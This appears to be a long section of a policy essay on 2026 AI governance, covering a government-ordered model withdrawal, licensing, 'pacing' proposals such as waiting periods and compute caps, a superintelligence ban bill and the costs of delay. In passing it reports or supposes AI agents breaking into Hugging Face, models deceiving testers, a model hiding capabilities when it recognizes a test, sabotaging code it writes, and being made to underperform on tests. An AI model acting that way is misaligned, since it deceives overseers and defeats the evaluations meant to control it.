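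### How discretion widens a narrow measure

The June 12 directive was very narrow, applying to two models from one company and lasting less than three weeks. Yet it affected every other frontier developer, because none of them knew what Anthropic had done wrong. By contrast, when the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, Boeing knew which software it had to correct, and Airbus knew its own aircraft could keep flying.

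Anthropic said that no model can currently resist every jailbreak, so if one minor jailbreak were enough to withdraw a model, the government could withdraw any model. The company thought applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Perhaps officials had a much narrower standard for withdrawal in mind, which only Fable 5 met. Competitors couldn't tell which standard applied, so they had to plan for both.

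Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance it will have to withdraw a model after launch, which would cost it $400 million. Its expected loss is $40 million. If agreeing to an informal request would remove that risk, the company should agree whenever doing so costs less than $40 million, even if no official has the authority to require it. A published standard weakens this pressure, because a company that knows it meets the standard has little to fear from refusing.

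Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether officials acted for safety or political reasons. The administration had been fighting Anthropic since February over the military's use of its models. The Center for American Progress accepts that the June directive may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but given this history it sees little reason to give officials the benefit of the doubt. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". If the department had published its reasons and Anthropic had been able to get a quick court ruling, people could have judged the decision on its merits.

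The directive could also affect ordinary users elsewhere. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. If many adopted them, people would have to prove their citizenship to use a chatbot, which would require much more surveillance than testing models before release.

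### Objections to well-designed licensing

Public standards and a right of appeal would not satisfy everyone. The James Madison Institute argues that if an AI company needs government approval to earn revenue, any administration can demand concessions in return. The first might be harmless, but a later one might concern what a model may say about politics. Limiting the power to four risks makes this harder, though an official who wants a favour can still delay accepting a company's evidence on biological weapons. Courts are a weak remedy for delay, because a model may be out of date before a judge rules. Licensing also raises a constitutional problem. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, is unsure whether model weights count as speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include the protections that speech receives.

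Testers may also be unable to keep up. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite the policy analyst Neil Chilson, who pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, testers would have about six models under review at any time if each review took 90 days, and about two if each took 30. When reviewers fall behind, a nominal 30-day review can take much longer, and waiting is expensive, as it was in nuclear licensing. RANE warns that such delays could help Chinese companies develop and sell competing models.

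Amodei's complaint about medical regulation may be the best evidence against his proposal. He thinks the FDA's procedures suit a slower pace of progress and rest on assumptions that AI will make obsolete. An agency that tests AI could easily become outdated too, and sooner, because AI changes faster. Amodei has seen a mild version of this problem at Anthropic, where he found that a fixed list of requirements can direct most compliance effort to things that turn out to matter very little. A company can rewrite its policy in a few months, but Congress may take years to amend a law. A licensing law would therefore need an expiry date or a requirement to drop tests that are no longer informative.

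Frazier and Rozenshtein concede many of the drawbacks of government review, even when it is voluntary, but argue that opponents compare it with the wrong alternative. Without settled rules, they wrote in May, officials would make deals with companies case by case and overreact when something frightened them. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic less than three weeks later, on June 12. The voluntary order they had defended was in force by then, but it made no difference because it only described what companies could choose to do. To prevent a repeat, Congress would have to limit what officials can do under older laws such as the export controls, and also tell AI companies what to test.

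## Speed limits on using AI to build better AI

The government's interventions in 2026 mostly concerned the release of models. But a developer can use a new model in its own research for months before releasing it, and that research may produce an even more capable one. If AI systems do most of this research, each generation could arrive sooner than the last, leaving testers, lawmakers and the people who fix software less time to respond. In the second half of 2026, people inside the AI companies began to argue for pacing, which means controlling how fast frontier capability grows without halting it. Pacing targets speed itself, so accelerationists can object to it more directly than to a safety test or a disclosure law.

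### How pacing became a proposal

*When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by the Anthropic Institute, a research group inside Anthropic, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase that May. In a test Anthropic runs regularly, a model has to make a small AI training program run faster. Claude achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025 and about a 52-fold one in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. People still chose most of the research problems and decided which results to trust.

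Anthropic argued in the post that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. It expected to use that option only if other leading developers verifiably did the same, because if one company stopped alone, that would mainly change who was in front. It wrote that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides, but left those questions for later research. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* noted that the post came days after the company confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. One of the critics, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, saw "zero chance" of a slowdown. He said Elon Musk would never slow down, let alone China.

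An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" followed on July 28. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. On the first day, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed it, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. According to an early count that Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed.

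The letter asks for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now, but Deseret News (2026) described it as a request to slow development until people can ensure that the models are controllable. Some signatories may well want that, but the wording allowed people with very different views to sign. One OpenAI employee, who posts as @viemccoy, promised accelerationist followers to fight "to ensure we don't pause forever". Another, Micah Carroll, thought that an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban might soon be urgently needed. Critics who call the letter a plan for stasis are attributing support for such a ban to everyone who signed.

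A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The attack alarmed even Sam Altman, who said the industry "may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could strengthen its defences, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei also gave the attack as one of two reasons for pacing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet. His other reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors.

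Anyone proposing a delay has to explain how people would use the time. Amodei thinks nobody had a good answer in 2023, when others first called for a pause, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn from them how later ones might go wrong. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 models could deceive people and attack computers, which gave researchers something to study, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes that each company give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common limits, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

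### The waiting period

On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a specific speed limit, which the September essay had lacked. A company that trained a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Part 2 also proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and government power to block models whose safeguards lag behind their abilities.

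Suppose a company finishes training Model B on March 1. With a 60-day wait, its researchers would keep using the older Model A to develop Model C until April 30. Meanwhile, evaluators could examine B. If B sometimes sabotages the code it writes, they could discover this before it had written any code for C.

Amodei chose a waiting period because companies have used AI in AI research for years, including for routine jobs such as writing code that filters training data. A ban on all such help would stop work that nobody considers dangerous, while a ban on only the dangerous kinds would need a list that could quickly become outdated. The waiting period depends on the model's age, so it doesn't need a list.

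The wait wouldn't prevent a hospital or a chemist from using Model B on March 2 if the model had passed its other tests. It restricts one use of a new model and covers only companies at or near the frontier. It also ends on a set date, so it can't become permanent merely because nobody knows how to satisfy it. But an agency that can lengthen the wait could turn 60 days into 600, and officials who are blamed for accidents would have reasons to do so. A law could guard against this by setting a maximum that only Congress can raise.

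Anthropic also adopted a weaker version. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), when the company trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security researchers can use the model during that time. Amodei called this an experiment and said the period might get longer.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. The company wanted time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, which means getting it to behave as its developers intend. It moved more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei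 seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). But smaller research projects continued, and Amodei wrote in a footnote that these would make up for "some (but far from all) of the delay", as quoted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

### How companies could game each kind of limit

The policy writer Anton Leicht complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, so opponents accuse its supporters of wanting things they don't want. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), he distinguishes three mechanisms. An input limit reduces the resources, such as compute, that go into AI development. A safety gate blocks further development until a company meets a safety standard. A speed limit allows only a certain amount of progress at a time. He would use all three in sequence.

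The most detailed input limit comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their compute and then move most of it away from research that makes AI more capable. Their example company starts out using 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% to serve customers. After the change, it uses 19% for that research and 51% for customers. Compute for capabilities research falls by about 70%, but the chips keep running and customers get more than twice as much computing. The change would delay the next model, but it would be a poor example of technological stasis.

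A company could evade the cap by running experiments on chips the auditor doesn't know about, labeling capabilities research as safety research, or training its next model on the answers it gives customers. Larsen and Dean would have the company log every job on its chips, including its user and model, and have an independent auditor verify the company's published totals. In supplements to the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that this basic method couldn't reliably verify a slowdown, but think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities research might be using 21%, which is 40% more than a 15% cap allows.

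An earlier plan from the same group deals with false labels differently. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest that companies spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. They would have to publish nearly all the code and results of the safety research, so a company that secretly used that research to find a way to make models more capable would be giving the discovery to its competitors.

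Safety gates are easiest to game through the evidence. A company can choose tests that its model is likely to pass, or argue that an ambiguous result is good enough, and a model that recognizes a test may hide what it can do. Lifland and colleagues think the ideal system would have independent assessors estimate each company's risk, with a monthly limit such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe. A company that stayed at that limit for a year would run a risk of 1 − 0.99^12, or about 11%. Nobody can estimate such a risk precisely enough to tell 0.9% from 1.1%, so a company could look for a lenient assessor, and a hostile official could look for a strict one. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that subjective assessments make a gate vulnerable to malicious or incompetent governments. Accelerationists have the most to fear from safety gates because a gate can stop development indefinitely.

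A speed limit in Leicht's sense requires someone to measure progress. Lifland and colleagues suggest an index that combines many tests, some of them secret so that companies can't train for them. A company close to the limit would still have a reason to make its model do badly on the tests. Amodei's waiting period avoids measuring the speed of progress, but somebody still has to decide which models have "significantly greater" capabilities, and a company could release ten small improvements and argue that none was significant.

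The exemption for safety work creates another loophole, because a team could spend the waiting period on "safety" projects that also improve the next model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, began partly as safety research and made ChatGPT possible. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean, posting as elifland and romeo (2026), distinguish waits that cover only a company's own use from waits that also cover outside use. If only the developer had to wait, a competitor could buy access to the new model and use it for AI research on the first day. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could evade almost any of these limits, including a wait, by using computers that nobody monitors.

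### How much time the limits would gain

Suppose that each generation of models takes 120 days to develop and that a dangerous ability is six generations away. Without a wait, the ability arrives after 720 days. If all research stopped for 60 days before each generation, each would take 180 days, and the ability would arrive after 1,080 days, almost a year later. That is the longest delay a 60-day wait per generation could cause at that pace.

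The real delay would be smaller because researchers would keep running experiments with the help of the previous model. If the new model would have made research 1.5 times as fast, 60 days of work with the old one would achieve as much as 40 days with the new one, so the wait would delay research by only 20 days. Over six generations, that adds up to 120 days instead of 360.

If the new model would make research *s* times as fast, a 60-day wait delays research by 60 × (1 − 1/*s*) days. The delay is about five days if each model speeds up research by 10%, and 54 days if each makes it ten times as fast. The wait therefore has little effect on ordinary progress but greatly slows the runaway progress that Amodei wants to prevent. During any 60-day period, researchers could use only the models that existed at its start, so the feedback loop couldn't repeat several times within a few weeks, at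 least if nobody cheated.

The AI Futures Project estimated the delays with a computer model of how AI research speeds up as AI does more of it. Lifland (2026) gives most of the results in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The results are medians of very wide ranges.

| Measure | Assumption | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Other research continues | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
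| 14-day wait | The company keeps it up throughout the period of rapid self-improvement | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60-to-90-day wait | Starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement | About 2 months until fully automated AI research, and 3.5–5 months until nearly all white-collar work |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research | Starts in January 2027 | About a year until an "intelligence explosion" |

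Lifland calls the assumption about the 60-to-90-day wait generous, since Amodei's version covers only significant improvements. Even under that assumption, the wait would delay full automation of AI research by little more than one waiting period. The group prefers a much longer wait, in which companies could do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier.

The estimate for the pretraining delay looks low, and Lifland thinks it is a slight underestimate. But a low figure makes sense because researchers keep finding better methods during the six weeks, and the company can use them when pretraining begins. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", but this is compatible with Lifland's figure. Amodei is comparing six weeks with the gap between American companies, which is rarely more than a few months. Anthropic could lose important customers over a six-week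 delay that makes little difference to when dangerous AI arrives.

These numbers depend heavily on how much AI speeds up research, which Anthropic and METR have had trouble measuring. The forecasters also have a reason to find Amodei's steps inadequate and their own cap effective. Larsen and Dean call the one-year figure a rough estimate and say they aren't very confident in any detail of their proposal. The ordering is more believable than the exact delays, because a cap cuts research immediately, while a short wait leaves researchers with a model almost as good as the newest one.

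### The reaction in September

According to Parekh, Musk and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft agreed with Amodei's first essay within hours of its publication. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed. President Trump called the warnings a hoax and linked them to opposition to data centres.

This repeats the mistake in Andreessen's manifesto of treating people with different aims as one campaign. People who fight a data centre want to stop it from being built, while Amodei wants data centres and his company needs them. A waiting period or a cap on research would change what the chips are used for. Trump's actions that month also favoured Amodei's plan more than Trump's words did, because the White House Accord asked companies to accept outside auditors or evaluators.

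David Sacks made a better point when he said that companies may slow down without government help. Anthropic later did so when it delayed pretraining, and OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer. But a company that slows down alone gives its competitors time to catch up. If several companies agree to slow down together, they may break antitrust law, which restricts agreements among competitors to limit what they produce. Amodei had written in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Sacks's point is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic can't act without a law, but it doesn't show how the whole industry could slow down without one.

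In August, Sacks had also accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. The comparison fits Amodei's proposal for testing models before release better than it fits a waiting period, which a company can wait out without anyone's approval. Amodei told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic tries to propose measures that slow down frontier companies while "*advantaging* smaller competitors". The waiting period would do that if it covered only companies at or near the frontier.

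Huang and Amodei disagree about more than speed. They have long argued about China and open-source AI, and the September plan called on the United States to maintain its controls on chip exports to China. Nvidia would lose sales from tighter export controls, but a waiting period wouldn't reduce the number of chips that AI companies need. Amodei first proposed the waiting period in November, so neither Huang nor Trump could have been responding to it in September.

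David Karpf, a political communication scholar, raised the question of self-interest, and there are some grounds for suspicion. Anthropic published its June post just after filing to sell shares, and warnings about the power of AI also advertise the company's product. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading after the November essay. A company near the front might also like a rule that makes it harder to overtake. But Anthropic's own delay gives its rivals six weeks, and a wait covering only frontier companies would help smaller ones catch up. Even if Amodei's motives were entirely commercial, a 60-day wait would slow AI research by the same amount.

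### Whether rivals would slow down

The most serious objection to pacing is that a company or country that slows down will be overtaken by one that doesn't. Axios compared the AI companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. Each company might prefer that everyone slow down, but by continuing, it can take the lead if the others slow down and avoid falling behind if they don't.

So far there is little sign that one company's restraint leads others to hold back. A day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's latest advance, according to Constantin. Musk's agreement with the September essay is only weak evidence against Giansiracusa's prediction, because agreeing with an essay requires no sacrifice.

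This objection works well against voluntary delays but much less well against the letter. The signatories wrote that companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, so they asked for tools that would let everyone slow down together. Within the United States, a federal law could apply the same wait to every frontier company, so the companies would lose little ground to each other.

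An American law wouldn't bind China. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. By the AI Futures Project's estimates, a 60-to-90-day wait would use two to five months of that lead if Chinese developers didn't slow down at all. The lead is smaller by some measures, such as one that puts Kimi three months behind in general ability.

Lifland and colleagues, who support pacing, reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which train on the outputs of American models and could steal American methods. If American models were less capable, Chinese companies would have less to copy. This is plausible, but the effect would be weakest on a Chinese company that does most of its own research.

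In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026), writing for the research group Forethought, argues that a few months' lead in research matters less than America's advantage in compute of about nine to one. As AI takes over more of the research, additional chips can run more automated researchers and experiments, so the United States could slow down for a while and still move faster later. Parrack also considers a case in which China pools its compute while American companies keep theirs separate. If four American companies each held an equal share of the American total, each would have only 2.25 times as much compute as China. The argument also depends on effective export controls, because China could otherwise buy the chips it lacks.

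Amodei accepts that the United States must stay ahead, which is one of his reasons for rejecting a pause. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports his argument that the country has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back, such as export controls. Lifland thinks this isn't enough, because he believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably require international coordination.

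The China objection therefore applies to the actual proposal, and its strength depends on the length of the delay. The United States would lose very little from a two-week delay but could lose its lead from a year under a 15% cap, unless Chinese progress also slowed or the advantage in compute proved as useful as Parrack expects.

### An accelerationist case for pacing

Leicht and the writer Venkatesh Rao have each made an accelerationist case for pacing. Leicht thinks the worst outcome for a techno-optimist is a frightened government taking control of the industry, perhaps by nationalizing companies or deciding who may use AI. This is most likely if AI advances so fast that politicians have no time to prepare anything better. They might then shut down one or two companies, or forbid all new models. A moderate limit prepared in advance could make such a crackdown less likely.

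Leicht also points out that pacing could replace other regulation. Slower progress would give programmers more time to fix their software before the next model arrived. The government would then have less reason to prescribe how companies build their models, so someone who opposes nearly all other safety rules could still support a speed limit.

The Commerce Department's action in June supports the first part of this argument, since officials with no settled procedure made Anthropic withdraw two models at once. But an accelerationist can reply that the auditors and compute records needed for a modest limit, such as a 15% cap on research, would also make a crackdown easier to enforce, because the government could use them to verify a cap of zero. Whether pacing protects the industry depends on how hard it is for officials to tighten the limit once they can enforce it.

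## From a six-month pause to a ban on superintelligence

A speed limit would still let frontier models improve, but some safety advocates want development above a certain level to stop, whether for a few months, until certain conditions are met, or permanently. These proposals come closest to what accelerationists say they oppose, but they differ widely in what they would stop and how the halt would end.

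### Three texts in three and a half years

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and said this did not mean a pause on AI development in general. Companies could have kept selling and improving their existing models while they wrote shared safety rules with outside experts. The letter urged governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly.

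The scope was narrow, because only a handful of companies could have trained such a model in 2023. The letter was vaguer about when the pause would end. It asked for "at least" six months, with no maximum, and also said that companies should develop powerful systems only once people were confident that the effects would be positive, a condition that could take decades to meet. No leading company paused.

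The same institute organized the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would not be lifted before there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that this will be done safely and controllably. The preamble says that AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity, and describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which no model on sale at the time could do.

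The Statement allows for the prohibition to end, but it doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree. Biologists changed their minds about *E. coli* K-12 after an experiment with a clear result. Nobody could run the equivalent experiment on a superintelligence, because the Statement would forbid building one. Researchers could test methods of control on weaker systems, but those who doubt that the results would apply to a superintelligence would have no reason to join a consensus. The prohibition could therefore last indefinitely, even though the Statement doesn't require that.

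Senator Bernie Sanders later quoted both texts in *AI Data Center Moratorium*, a bill to halt the construction of new AI data centres. Neither text proposed such a halt, and companies need data centres to run existing models as well as to train new ones.

In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would permanently ban superintelligence and pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency has rules. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* that the pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 operations or more.

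| | Letter, 2023 | Statement, 2025 | Act's pause, 2026 | Act's ban, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What stops? | Training systems stronger than GPT-4 | Developing superintelligence | Developing systems that take 10^25 operations or more | Developing or deploying superintelligence |
| How does it end? | After at least six months | Scientific consensus and public support | A new department is staffed and has rules | It doesn't |
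| Who decides? | The companies, or governments if they fail to agree | Nobody named | The new department | Congress, by repealing the law |
| Penalties | None | None | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" | The same |

The Act's compute threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of SB 1047's. Training at that threshold costs about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour, so the pause would apply to start-ups that SB 1047 did not cover. It would also stop anyone from training a new model on the scale of the best ones of mid-2024.

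### What the law would count as superintelligence

The sponsors' September 3 summary defines superintelligence in two ways. The first covers systems with "capabilities that match or exceed human cognitive performance" in "a broad range of domains or tasks". The second covers any AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

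Read literally, the first definition could cover models that were already on sale. It requires only that a system match people in a broad range of tasks, and it doesn't say which people. The best models of 2026 match an ordinary adult in programming, mathematics, translation and many other subjects, but in most fields they fall short of the leading expert. At a conference in November, Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, said that today's models already count as artificial general intelligence, a common name for AI that equals people in all areas.

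The summary also covers a system that "can easily be modified" to reach this level. A developer can't know what modifications others will discover, as with the open-weight models in the SB 1047 debate. A model might be legal when released and become a banned superintelligence when somebody connects it to better tools.

The wording then seems to have changed. According to Stan, the text that the sponsors introduced on September 23 covers only systems that beat human performance in *most* domains or tasks. This is narrower, but somebody has to list the tasks. Suppose officials test a model on 100 tasks and it beats people at 55, so it counts as superintelligence. If they add 20 tasks that depend on eyesight and the model fails them all, it beats people at 55 of 120, or 46%, and is legal again.

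Another part of the bill may matter more for existing models. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include being able to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify their own functions. As written, such a ban would almost certainly cover models already on sale. Frontier models have deceived people in tests, and in 2025 Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave significant help with biological weapons. Stan describes a system's ability to modify itself only as a warning sign for officials to watch for, which would be a much milder rule than a ban.

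The difference matters because the new agency would supervise the "destruction" of any superintelligence, so a company would have to delete any product that met the definition. Casar probably doesn't want this for today's chatbots. He told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

Better drafting could solve some of these problems, but it would still be hard to decide how capable an AI must be before the law applies. If the law covers only AI that outperforms everyone at nearly everything, officials can't apply it until such a system exists, and by then it may be too late to stop that system. A lower threshold would let officials act earlier, but it would also cover useful products. The law could reasonably list dangerous abilities instead, provided that it specifies a test and a threshold for each. "Can deceive humans" has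 neither, so it might cover a program that bluffs at poker.

### Prison, dissolution and the end of the pause

Unlike the final text of SB 1047, the new bill includes prison sentences for developers of up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves it. The summary applies both penalties to anyone who attempts to violate or circumvent "the pauses and prohibitions". An executive could therefore face prison for training a $14 million model during the pause, though Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says the longest sentences would apply "in some cases".

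Severe penalties make the vague definition a bigger problem. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. Until a court ruled, a careful company would stay far below the limit, so the law would discourage much more than it banned.

The pause would start at once and end when the new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. People know how to do both, so this condition is better than requiring proof that AI is safe. But AI companies can't do either, whereas Boeing could end the grounding of the 737 MAX by correcting its software. A Congress that wanted the pause to continue could underfund the department, and a president who wanted it to end could rush out weak rules. Rule-making is also slow. The department would have to write its rules from scratch, and NIH took sixteen months to get a rewrite of its existing DNA guidelines through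 hearings and legal review.

Development wouldn't return to normal afterwards. Licensing would be mandatory, unlike under Trump's voluntary framework. Companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI, and they would have to submit plans before development and get approval before deployment.

The sponsors argue that they are holding AI companies to their own promises. Their press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, quotes pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop if safeguards fell behind, and says that none has taken meaningful steps to keep them. This is too harsh on OpenAI, which had paused some training for two weeks that summer, but fair about Anthropic, which had withdrawn its 2023 promise in February.

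Safety advocates disagree about the bill. According to Fortune, some employees of AI companies endorsed it, but it is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

### Why Hendrycks gave up on narrow rules

Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, whose sister organization co-sponsored SB 1047. At a New York Times conference on November 18, 2026, he called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. He said he used to favour narrow technical rules, but AI companies had blocked them for years, so "we're going to need a more blunt intervention" (Constantin, 2026, *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*). He thought the midterm elections had shown how strongly voters feel about AI, which gave politicians room to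 discuss a pause openly.

His pause would exempt narrow models, such as voice models and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models. They would spend the time making those models more reliable, fixing jailbreaks, and helping to patch critical infrastructure. A large industry would keep running, but calling the pause "indefinite" leaves open how it would end. Hodak objected that enforcing it would take a surveillance state.

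Hendrycks is partly right about the companies, because OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047 and Wiener weakened SB 53 to satisfy opponents. Three states have since passed frontier AI laws, but none limits what companies may release, so Hendrycks can reply that the industry accepted only rules that didn't restrain it.

He argues that a blunt rule is easier to pass, although the obstruction he describes doesn't make such a rule better targeted. Any voter can understand a pause, while a dispute over the cost of fine-tuning interests mainly lobbyists. Accelerationists who helped defeat SB 1047 should find his position uncomfortable, because the bill would have let companies train models of any size if they managed the risks, and a leading supporter now wants the largest training runs stopped. They may reply that he would eventually have asked for a pause even with SB 1047 in force. That is possible,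 but he says he would not have.

### What a year's delay costs

Andreessen calls deaths from delayed AI a form of murder but doesn't estimate how many there would be. About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or roughly 0.76%. The most generous assumption about AI is that it would end all deaths on the day it arrived. In that case, a one-year delay would lead to about 62 million deaths that AI would have prevented.

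But advanced AI might also kill everyone. If a year of safety work lowered that risk by one percentage point, from 10% to 9%, it would save 82 million people on average, more than the delay costs. If it lowered the risk by half a point, it would save 41 million, and waiting would be a mistake. For people now alive, the delay breaks even at a reduction of about 0.76 points. (With a starting risk of 10%, the exact figure is nearer 0.7, because some of those who die during the wait would have died in the catastrophe anyway.)

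The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption about AI | Reduction in extinction risk at which a year's delay breaks even |
|---|---|
| It ends all deaths at once | 0.76 points |
| It ends all deaths, but a year's delay to AI delays the cures by only three months | 0.19 points |
| It prevents one death in ten | 0.076 points |
| It prevents one death in ten, for people who then live ten more years, while extinction would cost the average person forty | 0.019 points |
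| It ends all deaths, and 100 future people count for each person now alive | 0.0075 points |

Slow benefits don't by themselves make delay less harmful. Even if every cure takes ten years to reach patients, a year's delay makes each one arrive a year later. Delay does less harm when something other than AI limits progress, such as clinical trials or a shortage of doctors, or when existing models can continue some of the medical research. Hendrycks pointed out that most frontier companies have few people working on healthcare, because their revenue comes from coding. That is weak evidence that delay would do less harm, since medical researchers elsewhere use the same general models.

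Long delays are much harder to justify to people alive today. At a constant death rate, about 7% of them would die in ten years and 14% in twenty. To break even, a twenty-year ban would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 14 percentage points, which is impossible if the total risk is 5%. Amodei's 60-day wait would break even if it cut the risk by about 0.12 points, even if it delayed every benefit by the full 60 days.

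The effect of a delay also depends on a person's age. A healthy 22-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07% chance of dying within a year, while an 85-year-old's chance is closer to 9%, so a delay that is good for the younger person may be terrible for the older one.

### Bostrom's case for hurrying

In early work, Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk mattered far more than speed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asks what would be best for people already alive and gets a very different answer. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

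His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without it. With it, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and at that death rate people would live about 1,400 more years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives the longer life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to the original 40, the risk would have to be below 33%.

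Comparing only launching now with never launching favours haste, because it leaves out the option of waiting for AI to become safer. When Bostrom adds this option, waiting is often best, typically for less than ten years. The case for an early launch is stronger when safety progress is very fast, because a short wait is enough, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. Valuing distant years less than near ones usually lengthens the wait, because most of those 1,400 years are far away.

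In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the real system. This is a case for a pause, but at a different time from the ones that the letter, the Act and Hendrycks propose.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) comes to nearly the opposite conclusion about timing. In its main model, a month's pause helps most at the start of the takeoff period, when AI is improving rapidly. A pause after about month 16 does harm, because the existing AI model is already dangerous and people remain exposed to it throughout the pause. At the start, a pause that moves research computing into safety work helps more than twice as much as an ordinary one. If all the computing is used to serve customers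 instead, researchers learn only half as fast. According to the paper, Bostrom could be right if stronger models make safety research much more productive, so the two disagree mainly about how much researchers can learn from weaker models.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström is appalled by Bostrom's paper and objects that it leaves out future generations and ignores what people want. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He also wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and notes that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. The lack of consent is a strong objection to treating the 97% as a policy, but a weaker argument for an indefinite ban, because most people haven't consented to dying of old age either, and some would want the chance to avoid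 it.

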